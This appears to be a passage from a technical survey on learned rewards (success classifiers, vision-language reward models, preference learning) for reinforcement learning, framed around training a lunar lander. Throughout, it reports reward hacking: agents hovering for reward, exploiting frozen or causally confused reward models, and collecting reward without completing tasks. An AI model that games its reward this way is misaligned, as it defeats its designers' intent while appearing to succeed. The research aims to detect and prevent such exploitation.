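|---|---|---|
| 200 true landings | 190 | 10 |
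| 9,800 other states | 490 | 9,310 |

The classifier is right 95% of the time, yet only 190 of the 680 states it classifies as landings, or 28%, are landings. In general, if π is the share of true landings,

$$P(\text{landed} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{0.95\,\pi}{0.95\,\pi + 0.05\,(1-\pi)}$$

To raise this to 90% at π = 0.02, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.2%.

Training makes the problem worse because the agent learns to reach states with high reward. Suppose that in most of the 490 false alarms, the craft is hovering just above the pad. Hovering is easier than landing and earns the same reward. If the agent learns to hover half the time and landings still make up only 2% of states, fewer than 4% of the flagged states are landings. The agent can also reach states unlike any in the training data, where the classifier's output is close to arbitrary.

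*Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019) reports that when some rewards were randomly flipped, false positives, which reward failures, slowed learning much more than false negatives, which miss successes. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) reports the same pattern for rewards from vision-language models, which take images and text as input. Random flips probably understate the harm from false positives, since a real classifier tends to make the same mistake in the same place, and the agent can keep going back there.

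### Adding the agent's own states as failures

One remedy is to keep retraining the classifier on whatever the agent is doing now. Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, call their method VICE. It follows the same cycle as adversarial imitation, with examples of success in place of the expert's demonstrations, and everything the agent does counts as a failure. If the agent starts hovering for reward, its hovering states become negative examples and their reward falls. The difficulty is that real landings become negative examples too. To allow for this, Fu and colleagues build the policy's own action probability into the classifier:

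$$D(s,a) = \frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)} + \pi(a\mid s)}, \qquad \text{reward} = \log D - \log(1-D) = f(s,a) - \log \pi(a\mid s)$$

In theory, f converges to the log-probability of success. If eᶠ is 0.9 and the policy chooses the action 30% of the time, D is 0.75 and the reward is 1.10. The reward adds f, about −0.11, to the usual maximum-entropy bonus for an uncommon action, about 1.20.

Fu and colleagues compared VICE with a fixed classifier whose negative examples came from a random policy, and with a true reward of 1 inside the goal region and 0 outside. The table gives the average final distance to the goal over five runs, so lower is better:

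| Task | Fixed classifier | VICE | True sparse reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Four-legged robot | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Pushing arm | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

The four-legged robot started 3 metres from its goal, so it learned almost nothing from the fixed classifier. Training with VICE worked better than training with the true reward on two tasks, probably because VICE's output rises gradually near the goal, although the robot's results varied a lot between runs. VICE needed between 500 and 10,000 success examples per task, which is a lot for a person to provide.

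### Asking people about the states that score highest

Singh and colleagues reduced that number by asking a person for a few labels during training. At fixed intervals, the program shows the person the state with the highest estimated probability of success since the last question. The labels are meant to stop the agent from exploiting false positives, which are among the states that the classifier rates highly. Asking about doubtful states, where g is near 0.5, worked poorly for them.

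This also finds rare successes. In the example above, 50 states chosen at random would include about one landing, while 50 chosen from the flagged states would include about 14.

The researchers tested this on a real robot arm that learned from camera images. Each task began with 80 success images, and the person answered 25 to 75 questions over one to four hours of robot time. The table gives success rates over 10 trials:

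| Task | VICE with questions | Questions only | VICE only | Fixed classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 100% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Put a book on a shelf | 100% | 0% | 60% | 0% |

When the two methods are combined, a "no" from the person adds no information, because VICE already treats the state as a failure. A "yes" adds a new success example, often of a kind missing from the original 80. For a lander, the first questions would probably be about low hovers and tilted touchdowns, where the person's judgement is most useful.

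### Predicting future success directly

Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Replacing Rewards with Examples*, skip the reward altogether. Their classifier C(s, a) estimates whether the agent will be in a successful state later, and the policy picks the actions with the highest C. The ratio C/(1 − C) equals the discounted probability of future success, which satisfies

$$\frac{C_t}{1-C_t} = (1-\gamma)\,p(\text{success}\mid s_t) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{C_{t+1}}{1-C_{t+1}}\right]$$

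The learner doesn't know p(success | s), but it has examples s* of successful states. Writing w for the estimated ratio at the next step and CE for cross-entropy, it minimises

$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(C(s^*,a),\,1\big) + (1+\gamma w)\,\mathrm{CE}\Big(C(s_t,a_t),\,\frac{\gamma w}{1+\gamma w}\Big)$$

The first term pushes C towards 1 on the examples. The second gives all other states a target based on C at the next step. If C is 0.4 there, w is 0.67, and with γ = 0.99 the target for the current step is 0.40. High values of C therefore spread backwards from the pad through the states that lead to it.

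This objective suits a stable end state, because it counts time spent in success. With γ = 0.99, a craft that stays landed forever has a ratio of 1. One that rests for two seconds (100 steps) and then tips over has a ratio of 0.63, and one that touches the pad for a single step has a ratio of 0.01. The simulation must keep running after touchdown for this to work.

Examples alone can't show how likely each state is to count as success, because the number of examples from a state also depends on how often the person visited it. Eysenbach and colleagues assume that the person visited states as often as the agent does. Suppose half the examples show landings on the left of the pad and half on the right, but the agent visits the left nine times as often. The learner then concludes that the right is nine times as likely to count as success. They also analyse a worst-case version that doesn't need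 this assumption, and argue that collecting new flights during training brings the method close to this version.

With 200 success examples per task, the method outperformed every other method tested on seven simulated manipulation tasks, including hammering a nail, where none of the others made any progress. It performed poorly on the harder tasks when it had only camera images. Its probabilities were also poorly calibrated, so C/(1 − C) isn't a reliable estimate of the chance of landing. The method failed when given whole demonstrations, presumably because most states in a demonstration aren't successes. A team using a recorded landing would therefore keep only the part where the craft is at rest.

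### Why one image may not show a landing

A photograph of a craft upright on the pad looks the same whether the craft is at rest, sliding or about to bounce. A single viewpoint can also mislead people. The section on testing describes an example, a simulated hand that only appeared to grasp an object.

A video clip helps a model judge motion better than a single frame does. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) trained a vision-language model to judge whether a robot completed its task. On robots and laboratories missing from its robot training data, the model scored a success above a failure 89% of the time when given ten frames, but 78% when given only the last frame.

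The definition of success matters as well. Fu and colleagues distinguish between an event that must happen at least once, at a set time, or at every step. Suppose a classifier checks a craft three times after touchdown. It gives one craft probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, and another, which bounces, 0.9, 0.01 and 0.01. If the checks are independent:

| Success must hold | Settled craft | Bouncing craft |
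|---|---|---|
| At least once | 0.999 | 0.90 |
| At the last check | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| At every check | 0.73 | 0.0001 |

Only the last two definitions separate the flights clearly. "Every check" should cover only a period after touchdown, because applying it to the whole flight would penalise the descent.

A required dwell time works the same way, but it shouldn't be too strict. A classifier that recognises a landed craft in 95% of frames will recognise it in 50 frames in a row only 8% of the time. Requiring 45 of the 50 raises this to 96%. Both figures assume that errors in different frames are independent. If a raised leg is hidden from the camera, it is hidden in all 50 frames, so a dwell time filters out bounces and momentary misclassifications but not errors that persist across frames.

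Sensor readings can resolve such cases. Lunar Lander's observations already include speed and leg contact, and a simple rule based on those values is likely to be more reliable than any judgement from video.

### Reward models that watch robots

Many robots lack such sensors, so researchers have trained general models to judge recordings of any task from a written instruction. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 of these models on 2,197 attempts from 14 sources. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, had a balanced accuracy of 0.77. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of successes judged correctly and the share of failures judged correctly, so guessing scores 0.50. If the model judged 77% of successes and 77% of failures correctly, and only 2% of attempts succeeded, about 6% of the attempts it judged successful would be real successes.

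The models did well when they only had to identify which object had moved. On assembly tasks, where success depends on contact, none scored above 0.60. That is discouraging for landing, which also depends on contact. One strong model often identified an ambiguity in its written reasoning but still labeled the attempt a success. Cropping the video to the decisive region raised the best model's score by 2.3 points.

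Such weaknesses can be hard to see in published scores. One specialised detector, RoboFAC-7B, had a reported accuracy of 80.6% on a test set in which 79.7% of attempts were failures. On a balanced set of 60 attempts, it classified 58 as failures. All five specialised detectors also scored below the general models they were built from.

Newer models have scored higher. FailBench includes recordings from ArmnetBench, a test of low-cost robot arms, and no model scored above 0.78 on them in the main comparison. On other ArmnetBench recordings, Chen found that GPT-6 Astra reached 93.3% and RoboJev 95.2%. The tasks and policies differed, so the higher scores may not be due entirely to better models. RoboJev had also been trained on that type of robot, and its balanced accuracy fell to 78.2% on unfamiliar ones, slightly below that of the model it was adapted from. A model that is 95% accurate is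 still only as good as the classifier in the worked example.

### What happens when agents train on them

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, trained a model to score finished attempts from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). On their benchmark of 2,831 attempts, its scores were off by 0.67 points on average, the smallest error of 22 models. They then trained a real robot arm with different sources of reward:

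| Reward | Moving a toy | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Human success labels | 75% | 90% |

*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) reports worse results with a smaller RoboReward model. With the paper's own reward model, a robot's success rate rose from 20% to 85% on a one-stage task and from 20% to 70% on a two-stage task. With RoboReward, it reached 55% and 20%. RoboReward often gave the top score when the robot moved the wrong object, which ended the episode early and reinforced the mistake. Each team's model did better in that team's own test. Each success rate comes from 20 trials, so a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 11 points. On FailBench, which comes from a third team, RoboReward 8B has a balanced accuracy of only 0.62.

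False positives can also ruin training completely. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), an agent learning to assemble a nut collected more and more reward from a vision-language model without ever completing the task. *SOLE-R1* (2026) compares the success that reward models reported with the success robots achieved, and finds that most failures with general models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro involved false positives. The paper's own model gives reward more sparingly, which reduces false positives, but it sometimes gives too little reward for near misses that an agent needs to learn from.

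Raising the threshold for labeling an attempt a success also reduces false positives but misses more real successes. *VLAW* (2026) found a model's plain yes-or-no answers too optimistic, and cut false positives substantially by accepting only attempts for which the probability of "yes" was above 0.8. A higher threshold is usually worthwhile because missed successes do less harm than false ones, provided that some successful attempts still pass.

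### Success or progress

Lee and colleagues also compared types of reward in simulation. Agents learned much more slowly from a learned success label than from a learned progress score, which did nearly as well as the true reward. But the true reward was itself a success label, and so was the human reward that performed best on the real robot. The slower learning therefore seems to come from errors in the learned labels, because a wrong success label reverses the signal, while a progress score that is off by one level out of five is still roughly right.

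Robometer, like many models that score progress, learns from recordings of successful attempts in which frame t of T has the label t/T. Training on elapsed time makes models too optimistic about attempts that stall or go backwards (*Yuheng*, 2026). For example, a lander falling too fast to brake passes through the same heights as one that lands safely, so such a model could score it at 0.9 just before impact.

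Liang and colleagues reduce this bias by adding comparisons between recordings, including failed attempts and successful attempts played partly in reverse. On unfamiliar robots, the average gap in final score between successes and failures was 0.08 with progress labels alone, 0.24 with comparisons added, and 0.32 when failed attempts were also included. But a reversed landing looks like a take-off, so a lander team would still need recordings of real crashes.

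A third option is to divide the task into steps and check whether each is complete. *RoboStep* (2026) tested this on 75 simulated tasks and found that vision-language models generally produced better policies when they checked steps than when they estimated overall progress. Rules with access to the simulator's exact state usually did even better, except with cloth and fluids, where success is hard to write as a rule. For a lander, the steps might be "over the pad", "slow and upright", "both legs down" and "at rest", all of which sensors can check.

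### Combining machine feedback with a sparse reward

If a team has a reliable signal for landing, it can use that signal to determine success and a model's judgement only to guide the agent. *RARM* (2026) trains agents on a progress reward together with the task's own success signal. But if the agent receives the progress score at every step, hovering can again earn more than landing.

*Event2Reward* (2026) instead uses the progress score as the potential in potential-based shaping, which removes this incentive. It also trains the model to lower the score when the robot moves further from completing the task.

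*Generalizable Dense Reward for Long-Horizon Robotic Tasks* (2026) uses a language model to split the task into subtasks and a vision-language model to estimate progress. It uses the progress estimates only during a short warm-up at the start, to set the agent's initial value estimates. The large model therefore doesn't have to run throughout training, and later experience can correct its mistakes. Success rates were up to 56 percentage points higher than the starting policy's, but at most 5 to 10 points higher than those of other reinforcement-learning methods.

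Language models can also compare flights in place of people. *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model* (2024) uses one this way and double-checks its answers to reduce random ones, because the model often can't distinguish two similar attempts. Nearly every pair shows two crashes early in a lander's training, so the model's answers would be least reliable then, which is also when the agent most needs help.

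## Training the agent and updating the reward together

A reward model is reliable only for flights like those that people have judged. As the agent trains, its flying changes, and the model has to score flights unlike any in its data. Most teams therefore keep collecting feedback and refitting the reward model during training.

### The loop

The standard version comes from *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, in which Christiano and colleagues repeat five steps:

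1. The agent acts in the environment, and the software records what happens.
2. The software cuts short segments from the recent recordings and picks pairs of them.
3. A person says which segment in each pair is better.
4. The software refits the reward model to all the comparisons so far, old and new.
5. The agent continues training on the new reward, and the cycle starts again.

These steps run at the same time, so the agent doesn't wait for the person. Because the reward keeps changing, the researchers chose learning algorithms that handle this well.

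In eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons per task nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. In seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each, most agents improved substantially, but only some did as well as with the true reward. People judged less than 1% of what the agents did. The researchers also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips and land upright, using 900 comparisons collected in under an hour. This result is the closest to landing a craft, though the robot can attempt a flip every few moments and a lander touches down only once per flight.

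Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting all the comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, an agent trained on the resulting reward sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies. A lander trained this way might similarly learn to avoid crashing without ever landing.

The basic loop of training the agent and updating the reward model has changed little since 2017, but agents can now start from demonstrations or from a period of exploration without labels. They can also learn from old recordings, using rewards recomputed with the latest reward model, and plan ahead with a learned simulation. Some policies trained this way have flown real drones.

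### Why landing is circular

Suppose an untrained agent lands by luck once in 10,000 flights. A person who watches 1,000 random flights, in 500 pairs, has a 9.5% chance of seeing a landing. Otherwise every comparison shows two failures. The person's answers then give the agent no reason to land, so the next 500 pairs are probably no more likely to include a landing.

Raters could break this circle by preferring the failures that come closest to a landing. That kind of help worked in the driving game Enduro, but Ibarz, Leike and colleagues found in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) that it can backfire. Their raters preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. The learned rewards then trapped agents in repetitive, fruitless behaviour, which the researchers call "reward pits". In Montezuma's Revenge, which requires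 a lot of exploration, raters marked down clips in which the character died, although the game's score doesn't penalise death, and the agent became passive. A lander could likewise learn to hover if raters penalise every crash before anyone has seen a landing.

This problem doesn't arise in many experiments because their synthetic raters use a dense reward. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) points out that real robot recordings often have only one success or failure label each. A method that explores well with a dense synthetic rater may therefore do much worse on a landing judged only by its outcome.

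### Starting from demonstrations

Ibarz and colleagues tested the use of demonstrations in nine Atari games. They first trained the agent to copy an expert's play from three to nine recorded games. They then collected 500 comparisons of the agent's play, fitted a reward model to them, and alternated between training the agent and updating the reward model, using up to 6,800 comparisons in total. A synthetic rater judged most of the comparisons using the game's score.

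Comparisons and demonstrations together beat imitation alone in at least seven of the nine games. The agents became better than humans at Pong and Enduro. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents made no progress from comparisons alone, and in Hero, extra comparisons didn't help without demonstrations. These three games are the most like landing, because random play rarely earns anything. Here are the average scores, with the agents in both right-hand columns also learning from the demonstrations:

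| Game | Demonstrator | Agent with learned reward | Agent with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hero | 71,000 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,200 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Private Eye | 72,400 | 52,000 | 42,500 |

Demonstrations got the agents started, but agents trained on the learned reward still performed well below the demonstrator. In Montezuma's Revenge, even an agent trained on the true reward fell far short, so errors in the learned reward don't explain most of the gap there.

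The results in the learned-reward column also used automatic labels. The software paired each of the first 1,000 agent clips with a random clip from a demonstration and marked the demonstration clip as better. These labels improved performance in all three hard games but worsened it in Breakout, because the demonstrator played badly.

Using just a fifth of the recorded demonstrations, typically one playthrough, significantly improved performance in the games where the agent needed help. Demonstrations also typically halved the human time needed to reach a given score.

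Poor demonstrations can hurt an agent that would have succeeded without them. In Enduro, where the demonstrator was relatively weak, demonstrations lowered the score, and gradually reducing the pressure to imitate them raised it again. But reducing that pressure lowered scores in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. An untrained lander almost never succeeds by chance, so a team should probably keep demonstrations of even clumsy landings in the data throughout training.

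### Starting closer to the pad

If nobody can fly the craft, a simulator can make the task easier by starting the craft just above the pad, upright and almost still. Suppose an untrained agent lands 30% of the time from there. Then 42% of random pairs of flights are informative because they contain one landing and one crash. Once the agent lands 80% of the time, the team raises the starting height until the rate falls back to 30%, and repeats this up to the full height. Keeping the landing rate between 30% and 80% ensures that at least 32% of pairs are informative throughout.

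The starting states have to be ones the craft could reach. Christiano and colleagues didn't assume they could choose starting states freely, partly because random states in complex tasks are often unreachable. For a lander, the last second of a demonstrated landing provides states that are known to be reachable. People also need to judge new flights at every stage, because a reward model fitted to flights near the pad has no data about the upper part of the descent. This method mostly suits simulators, since a real craft can't just be placed in mid-air.

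### Exploring where the reward model is uncertain

Another approach gives the agent extra reward for reaching states that the reward model is unsure about. Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, used this to teach a drone to fly continuous vertical loops. They trained five reward networks and gave the agent

$$\hat r_t = \text{average prediction} + |X_t|, \qquad X_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0, s_t^2)$$

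where s_t is the standard deviation of the five predictions. If the networks predict 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 for a low hover, the average is 0.5 and s_t is 0.2, which adds about 0.16 on average. If they all predict 0.5, the bonus is zero. New labels should shrink the bonus as the networks come to agree.

Before collecting any labels, they also let the drone explore, rewarding it for reaching states far from those it had visited. This gave raters more varied flights to compare.

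The table shows the best average score in training, under a hand-written reward. Each method after the second adds one part to the method above it, and the ± figures are standard deviations over three runs:

| Training method | Score |
|---|---|
| Hand-written reward | 432 ± 191 |
| Standard learning from comparisons | 239 ± 158 |
| With a loss that accounts for uncertainty | 281 ± 187 |
| With the exploration bonus | 154 ± 174 |
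| With the worst network reset before each update | 382 ± 81 |

The full method reached 88% of the score obtained with the hand-written reward, compared with 55% for standard learning from comparisons. That difference is about 1.4 standard errors with only three runs, which is weak evidence. Merk and colleagues name the bonus among the largest contributors. This fits their results on a simulated walking robot, but on the drone the bonus lowered the score until they added the resets.

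The drone agents often didn't explore beyond an initial half-flip. This was their most common failure, and it resembles a lander's. Merk and colleagues suggest more targeted exploration or a curriculum that starts with easier versions of the task.

They also trained a drone policy with 1,000 answers from one person, in 4 hours and 43 minutes including training time. The policy then flew loops on a real 220-gram drone without further training. With the same settings, the drone learned a vertical figure-of-eight for which nobody had written a reward. This is impressive, but raters have more to compare in this task than in a landing, because they can judge any second or so of a loop.

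A lander can also exploit the bonus by lingering in an uncertain state, such as a low hover, because the bonus is never negative. People then have to label those hovers before the agent stops returning to them. The bonus also can't help if all the networks make the same mistake, because they then show no uncertainty.

### Planning with a learned model

*UBP2* looks for informative states before the agent reaches them. It learns to predict how the environment responds to actions and uses those predictions to imagine several possible futures. It scores each future of H steps by

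$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\big(\hat r_t + \lambda_r\sigma^r_t + \lambda_d\sigma^d_t\big) + \gamma^H\big(\hat q_H + \lambda_q\sigma^q_H\big)$$

Here q̂ estimates the return after the last imagined step. The three σ terms measure uncertainty about the reward, the environment's response and that later return, and the λs set their weights. The agent takes the first action of the best plan, then plans again. Once the label budget runs out, it stops planning and follows a policy it was learning while it planned.

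On ten robot-arm tasks, the full method had an average success rate of 76.1% over training, compared with 62.6% for planning without the uncertainty terms and 60.8% for an earlier method that explores using only reward uncertainty. The gap was widest on some of the harder tasks. On one that requires sweeping an object into a hole, the full method scored 36.4% and planning without the uncertainty terms scored 1.1%.

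Removing only the term for uncertainty about the reward lowered the average from 76.1% to 75.5%, while removing only the term for uncertainty about the environment's response lowered it to 69.8%. In these tasks, uncertainty about the environment mattered more than uncertainty about what people wanted. The same may well be true of an untrained lander, which has to discover how to slow down before people can give it positive feedback for doing so.

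The method plans 7 to 11 steps ahead in the horizon tests. For Lunar Lander, 11 steps would be about a fifth of a second, so a plan would include the touchdown only just before it happened. For the rest of the descent, the agent would rely on q̂, which it can't estimate well until it has landed. The raters were synthetic and used the tasks' dense rewards.

Of these four solutions, demonstrations have the best evidence on tasks with sparse rewards. A team with a pilot should start with demonstrations, and could also use the pilot's landings to choose easier starting states. Exploration bonuses and planning are more useful for finding variations on a landing than for finding the first landing.

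### What happens when the reward stops changing

Ibarz and colleagues tested whether reward models from successful runs could train new agents by freezing the models and training agents from scratch. The new agents did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained while the reward was still changing, and they did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In these three games, their return under the reward model rose while their game score fell, because they had found behaviour that the model overvalued.

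The original agents sometimes found such loopholes too, but raters saw the behaviour in later clips and marked it down. Ibarz and colleagues saw lasting exploitation only with frozen rewards, though scores also dropped temporarily during normal training, especially when the labels contained mistakes. The three games that failed were the hard-exploration games, so a frozen reward for landing is especially suspect.

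### A reward that people can read

*Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2022) shows in more detail how stopping the labels too early can go wrong. Its reward model is a tree of yes-or-no tests. One test might be whether the craft is near the ground, and the next whether it is falling fast. Each path through the tree ends in a region with a fixed reward, so a person can read the whole reward function.

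To fit the tree, the program first uses the comparisons to estimate a score μᵢ for each judged episode i. It then shares that score equally among the episode's T steps. If episode i spends N_xi steps in region x, the reward for that region is

$$r_x = \frac{\sum_i (N_{xi}/T)\,\mu_i}{\sum_i N_{xi}}$$

The program keeps splitting regions where a split best explains the scores, then removes splits that don't improve its predictions enough to justify a larger tree.

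Suppose two flights each last 200 steps. One spends 100 steps high up and 100 near the ground, then lands and scores 2. The other hovers high up throughout and scores −2. The reward is then 0.01 per step near the ground and about −0.003 per step higher up. It does not depend on speed, and nothing in these two flights would make the program add speed.

Bewley and Lecue tested the method on Lunar Lander, a balancing pendulum, a maze and a simulated car. Each experiment used 600 to 620 labels, or about an hour of human time. They began with recordings of an agent that had trained on the true reward. When a synthetic rater compared these recordings, new agents trained on the learned rewards did as well as the original agent on the pendulum and car tasks, and slightly worse on Lunar Lander and the maze.

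Next, 62 survey participants compared the same recordings. Agents trained on these comparisons came close to the synthetic-rater results on the lander and the pendulum but failed on the other two tasks. In the maze, where the agent had to avoid lava and reach food, it learned most of the route but stopped short of the food because the reward was high across the whole upper third of the maze. Most recorded episodes that got that far had gone on to reach the food, so equal sharing gave as much credit for approaching the food as for reaching it.

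The car failed for a similar reason. It always started facing right, so most successful recordings showed it driving straight ahead. The learned reward penalised leaving a narrow corridor around that path. In one episode late in training, the car drove straight ahead for all 200 steps with the goal behind it, and that episode ranked in the top 10% by learned reward.

In the last experiment, one person compared episodes while the agent was training. In the first lander run, labelling ended after 100 flights. The learned reward favoured low altitude regardless of the craft's vertical speed, so the agent kept descending fast and crashed. Its return under the learned reward stayed high while its true return fell.

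Bewley and Lecue then repeated the run with the same 600 labels spread over 190 flights. This time the tree rewarded slow descent and penalised falling faster than 0.55 units. The craft slowed as it approached the ground, and its true return almost matched that of the agent in the original recordings. A second maze run, with the labels spread over 300 episodes, also succeeded.

The second lander run had used only 167 labels by flight 100, leaving 433 to correct the agent's later behavior. This explanation is convincing because the change is visible in the tree. Still, each schedule was run only once, and the single rater may have judged the second run differently after seeing the first fail.

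None of the trees fitted to human answers included a test on the agent's actions. People seem to judge where the craft is and how it moves, so a team that cares about fuel use may have to show it on the screen or add it to the reward separately.

### A schedule for labels and updates

Researchers have spread their labels over training in quite different ways:

| Study | Labels | Timing | New labels every |
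|---|---|---|---|
| Ibarz and colleagues | 6,800 | 500 first, then a falling rate | 100,000 steps |
| Merk and colleagues | 1,000 | About 200 first, then about 10 at a time | 400,000 steps |
| Bewley and Lecue, second lander run | 600 | 2 in the first batch, rising to 60 | 10 flights |

Ibarz and colleagues schedule about a third of the labels for the first tenth of training. Christiano and colleagues also reduce the labeling rate over time, so that the agent has a useful reward from the start and the reward model can still adapt later. Bewley and Lecue instead make the batches of comparisons larger over time, because new flights keep joining the pool. At a constant rate, early flights would receive more than their share of the comparisons.

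No schedule is best for every method. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, the rival methods did worse with the paper's own changing schedule than with their usual uniform one. For a lander, the timing should probably depend on when landings appear. With 1,000 labels and a fixed horizon, a reasonable plan would be:

1. Spend 150 labels before training, on pairs that mix demonstrated landings with crashes and hovers.

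2. Spend no more than 50 until the agent lands in about 5% of flights. At this stage, demonstrations and easier starts will help more than extra comparisons.

3. Spend about 600 once landings appear, in batches of 30 to 50. Include recent flights with the highest learned return, since these are the most likely to show the agent exploiting a mistake.

4. Hold the reward fixed for about 100,000 steps between updates. Then refit it to all the labels, restore its usual scale and recompute the rewards of any stored flights. Ibarz and colleagues rescale because agents are very sensitive to the size of the reward.

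5. Keep the last 200 for when the agent seems finished. Continue training, and if the learned return rises while landings become rarer, start labelling again.

A reward model can fit its training comparisons long before the agent has learned anything, so high accuracy on them isn't a good reason to stop training. In *Learning a Reward Function using Preference Comparisons*, a short programming example from the imitation library, a reward model for a pendulum ends up agreeing with 96% of its 200 training comparisons, but the agent's true return is about −1,200 at the start and −1,210 at the end. The example is deliberately brief, with 5 rounds of training instead of the recommended 60.

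### Learning without a reward model

Some methods use comparisons to change the policy directly. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred behaviour more likely and rejected behaviour less likely. *SP3O* explains that DPO and its relative P3O were designed for single decisions, such as writing one answer. They extend to longer tasks only if actions have predictable results, and they need whole trajectories that start from the same state. Other methods make small random changes to the policy and move it in the direction that people prefer. These work even when actions have random results, but they usually learn more slowly.

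*SP3O* works with short segments that start anywhere. It collects many answers about each pair and converts the share P of answers that favour the first segment into an estimated difference in return, log(P/(1 − P)). If 40 of 50 answers favour one segment, the estimated difference is 1.39, and the update makes that segment's actions more probable in proportion to that difference. If all 50 favour it, as they often would when one segment shows a landing and the other a crash, the estimate is infinite and a programmer would have to cap it.

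In three simulated robot tasks, at least one version of *SP3O* beat DPO, P3O and a random-change method when episodes were longest. The researchers left out environments where episodes often end early, such as the standard lander. Their synthetic rater also took into account what happened after each segment, which a person shown only the middle of a descent would have to guess.

The method's main drawback is the number of answers it needs. The experiments used 100 policy updates and 50 answers per pair. With 1,000-step episodes and 50-step segments, that comes to about 4.5 million answers, whereas Christiano and colleagues used 700 comparisons per robot task. *SP3O* suggests using a rule or another AI system as the rater, but a rule that recognises landings could itself serve as the reward.

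Without a reward model, the team has no function it can use to score unjudged flights or train a second agent, and none it can check for mistakes such as rewarding low altitude at any speed. The agent can't exploit a reward model's errors, but it can still learn to look good to the raters. If the agent never lands, methods without a reward model have no landings to make more likely.

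## Testing a learned reward and diagnosing its failures

A reward model can agree with nearly every human comparison and still produce an agent that crashes. It makes sense to run tests that take minutes before those that take days, because the quick ones often reveal a mistake before anyone starts a long training run.

### Held-out comparisons

The easiest test is to hold out some comparisons, fit the reward model to the rest, and count how many held-out answers it predicts correctly. The team should hold out whole flights, not just pairs. Otherwise the flights in a test pair will also appear in many training pairs, and the model may do well by memorising them.

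Overall accuracy can hide the errors that matter most. At a landing rate of 2%, about 20 of 500 pairs compare a landing with a crash, and a model can get all of them wrong and still be 96% accurate. The team should therefore report accuracy separately for each type of pair, such as landings against crashes and landings against hovers.

The agent may also fly in ways that the test pairs don't cover. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that accuracy can mislead if the test pairs differ from what the current policy produces. In experiments on language models, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found that accuracy on the training prompts predicted which reward model would train the best policy much better than accuracy on a general benchmark did. If someone knows the true reward, another option is the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which *Specifying Reward Functions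 for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses to avoid training policies.

### Accurate reward models that fail

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) examines how misleading accuracy can be. Causal confusion occurs when a model relies on something that accompanies success without causing it, such as the side from which a pilot happened to approach.

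They trained an expert agent on the true reward and recorded 324 trajectories, replacing between none and all of its actions with random ones. A synthetic rater compared every possible pair, which gave 52,326 comparisons. They fitted a neural network to these, tested it on 1,770 pairs from 60 new trajectories, and trained three agents per task on the result:

| Task | Accuracy on test pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
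|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target with an arm | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward gave the poor agents a higher return than the good ones. In the reaching task, for example, the poor agents scored 45 under the learned reward, while agents trained on the true reward scored 3. The poor agents had therefore optimised the reward they were given, but that reward was wrong.

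The reaching arm folded up and spun very fast because high speed was slightly correlated with high reward in the training data. The feeding robot moved the spoon towards the patient's head and even behind it. Nearly all the recorded trajectories approached from the front, so the model learned to reduce the signed difference between spoon and mouth, which keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth.

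In an appendix, Tien and colleagues report a reward model for Lunar Lander that was 94.3% accurate, but agents trained on it had an average true return of −747, compared with +179 for agents trained on the true reward. A craft that simply falls gets about −115. They don't describe the flights, but the standard reward penalises distance and tilt without limit, so the craft may have climbed far above the screen or spun round. The formula they print for the true reward leaves out the ±100 for landing or crashing. If the synthetic rater used that formula, it compared how the craft approached the pad without counting whether it landed or crashed.

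They then looked for conditions that make the problem worse. Removing irrelevant inputs greatly helped the reaching task. Noisy answers did serious harm that was not reflected in accuracy. Some models with 99.5% accuracy led to worse behaviour than models with 98.5%. When the inputs to the feeding task's reward model left out the food, success fell from 97% to 4% because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A lander's reward model might fail in a similar way if its inputs left out leg contact.

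On the scratching task, adding an input that showed whether the robot had just scratched the itch helped, but more data and a larger network didn't. The network could have inferred this from the information it already had, but it hadn't learned to. This is a good reason to give a lander's reward model an explicit "at rest on the pad" input if sensors can provide one.

Two obvious remedies failed. A penalty for leaving the training data made performance worse, because the agent found ways to exploit the penalty. Collecting new comparisons over 50 rounds of training didn't solve the problem. This second result conflicts with the Atari and lander experiments in which later labels corrected earlier mistakes. Tien and colleagues describe their test of repeated collection as preliminary, so continued labelling still seems worth trying, but it isn't guaranteed to work.

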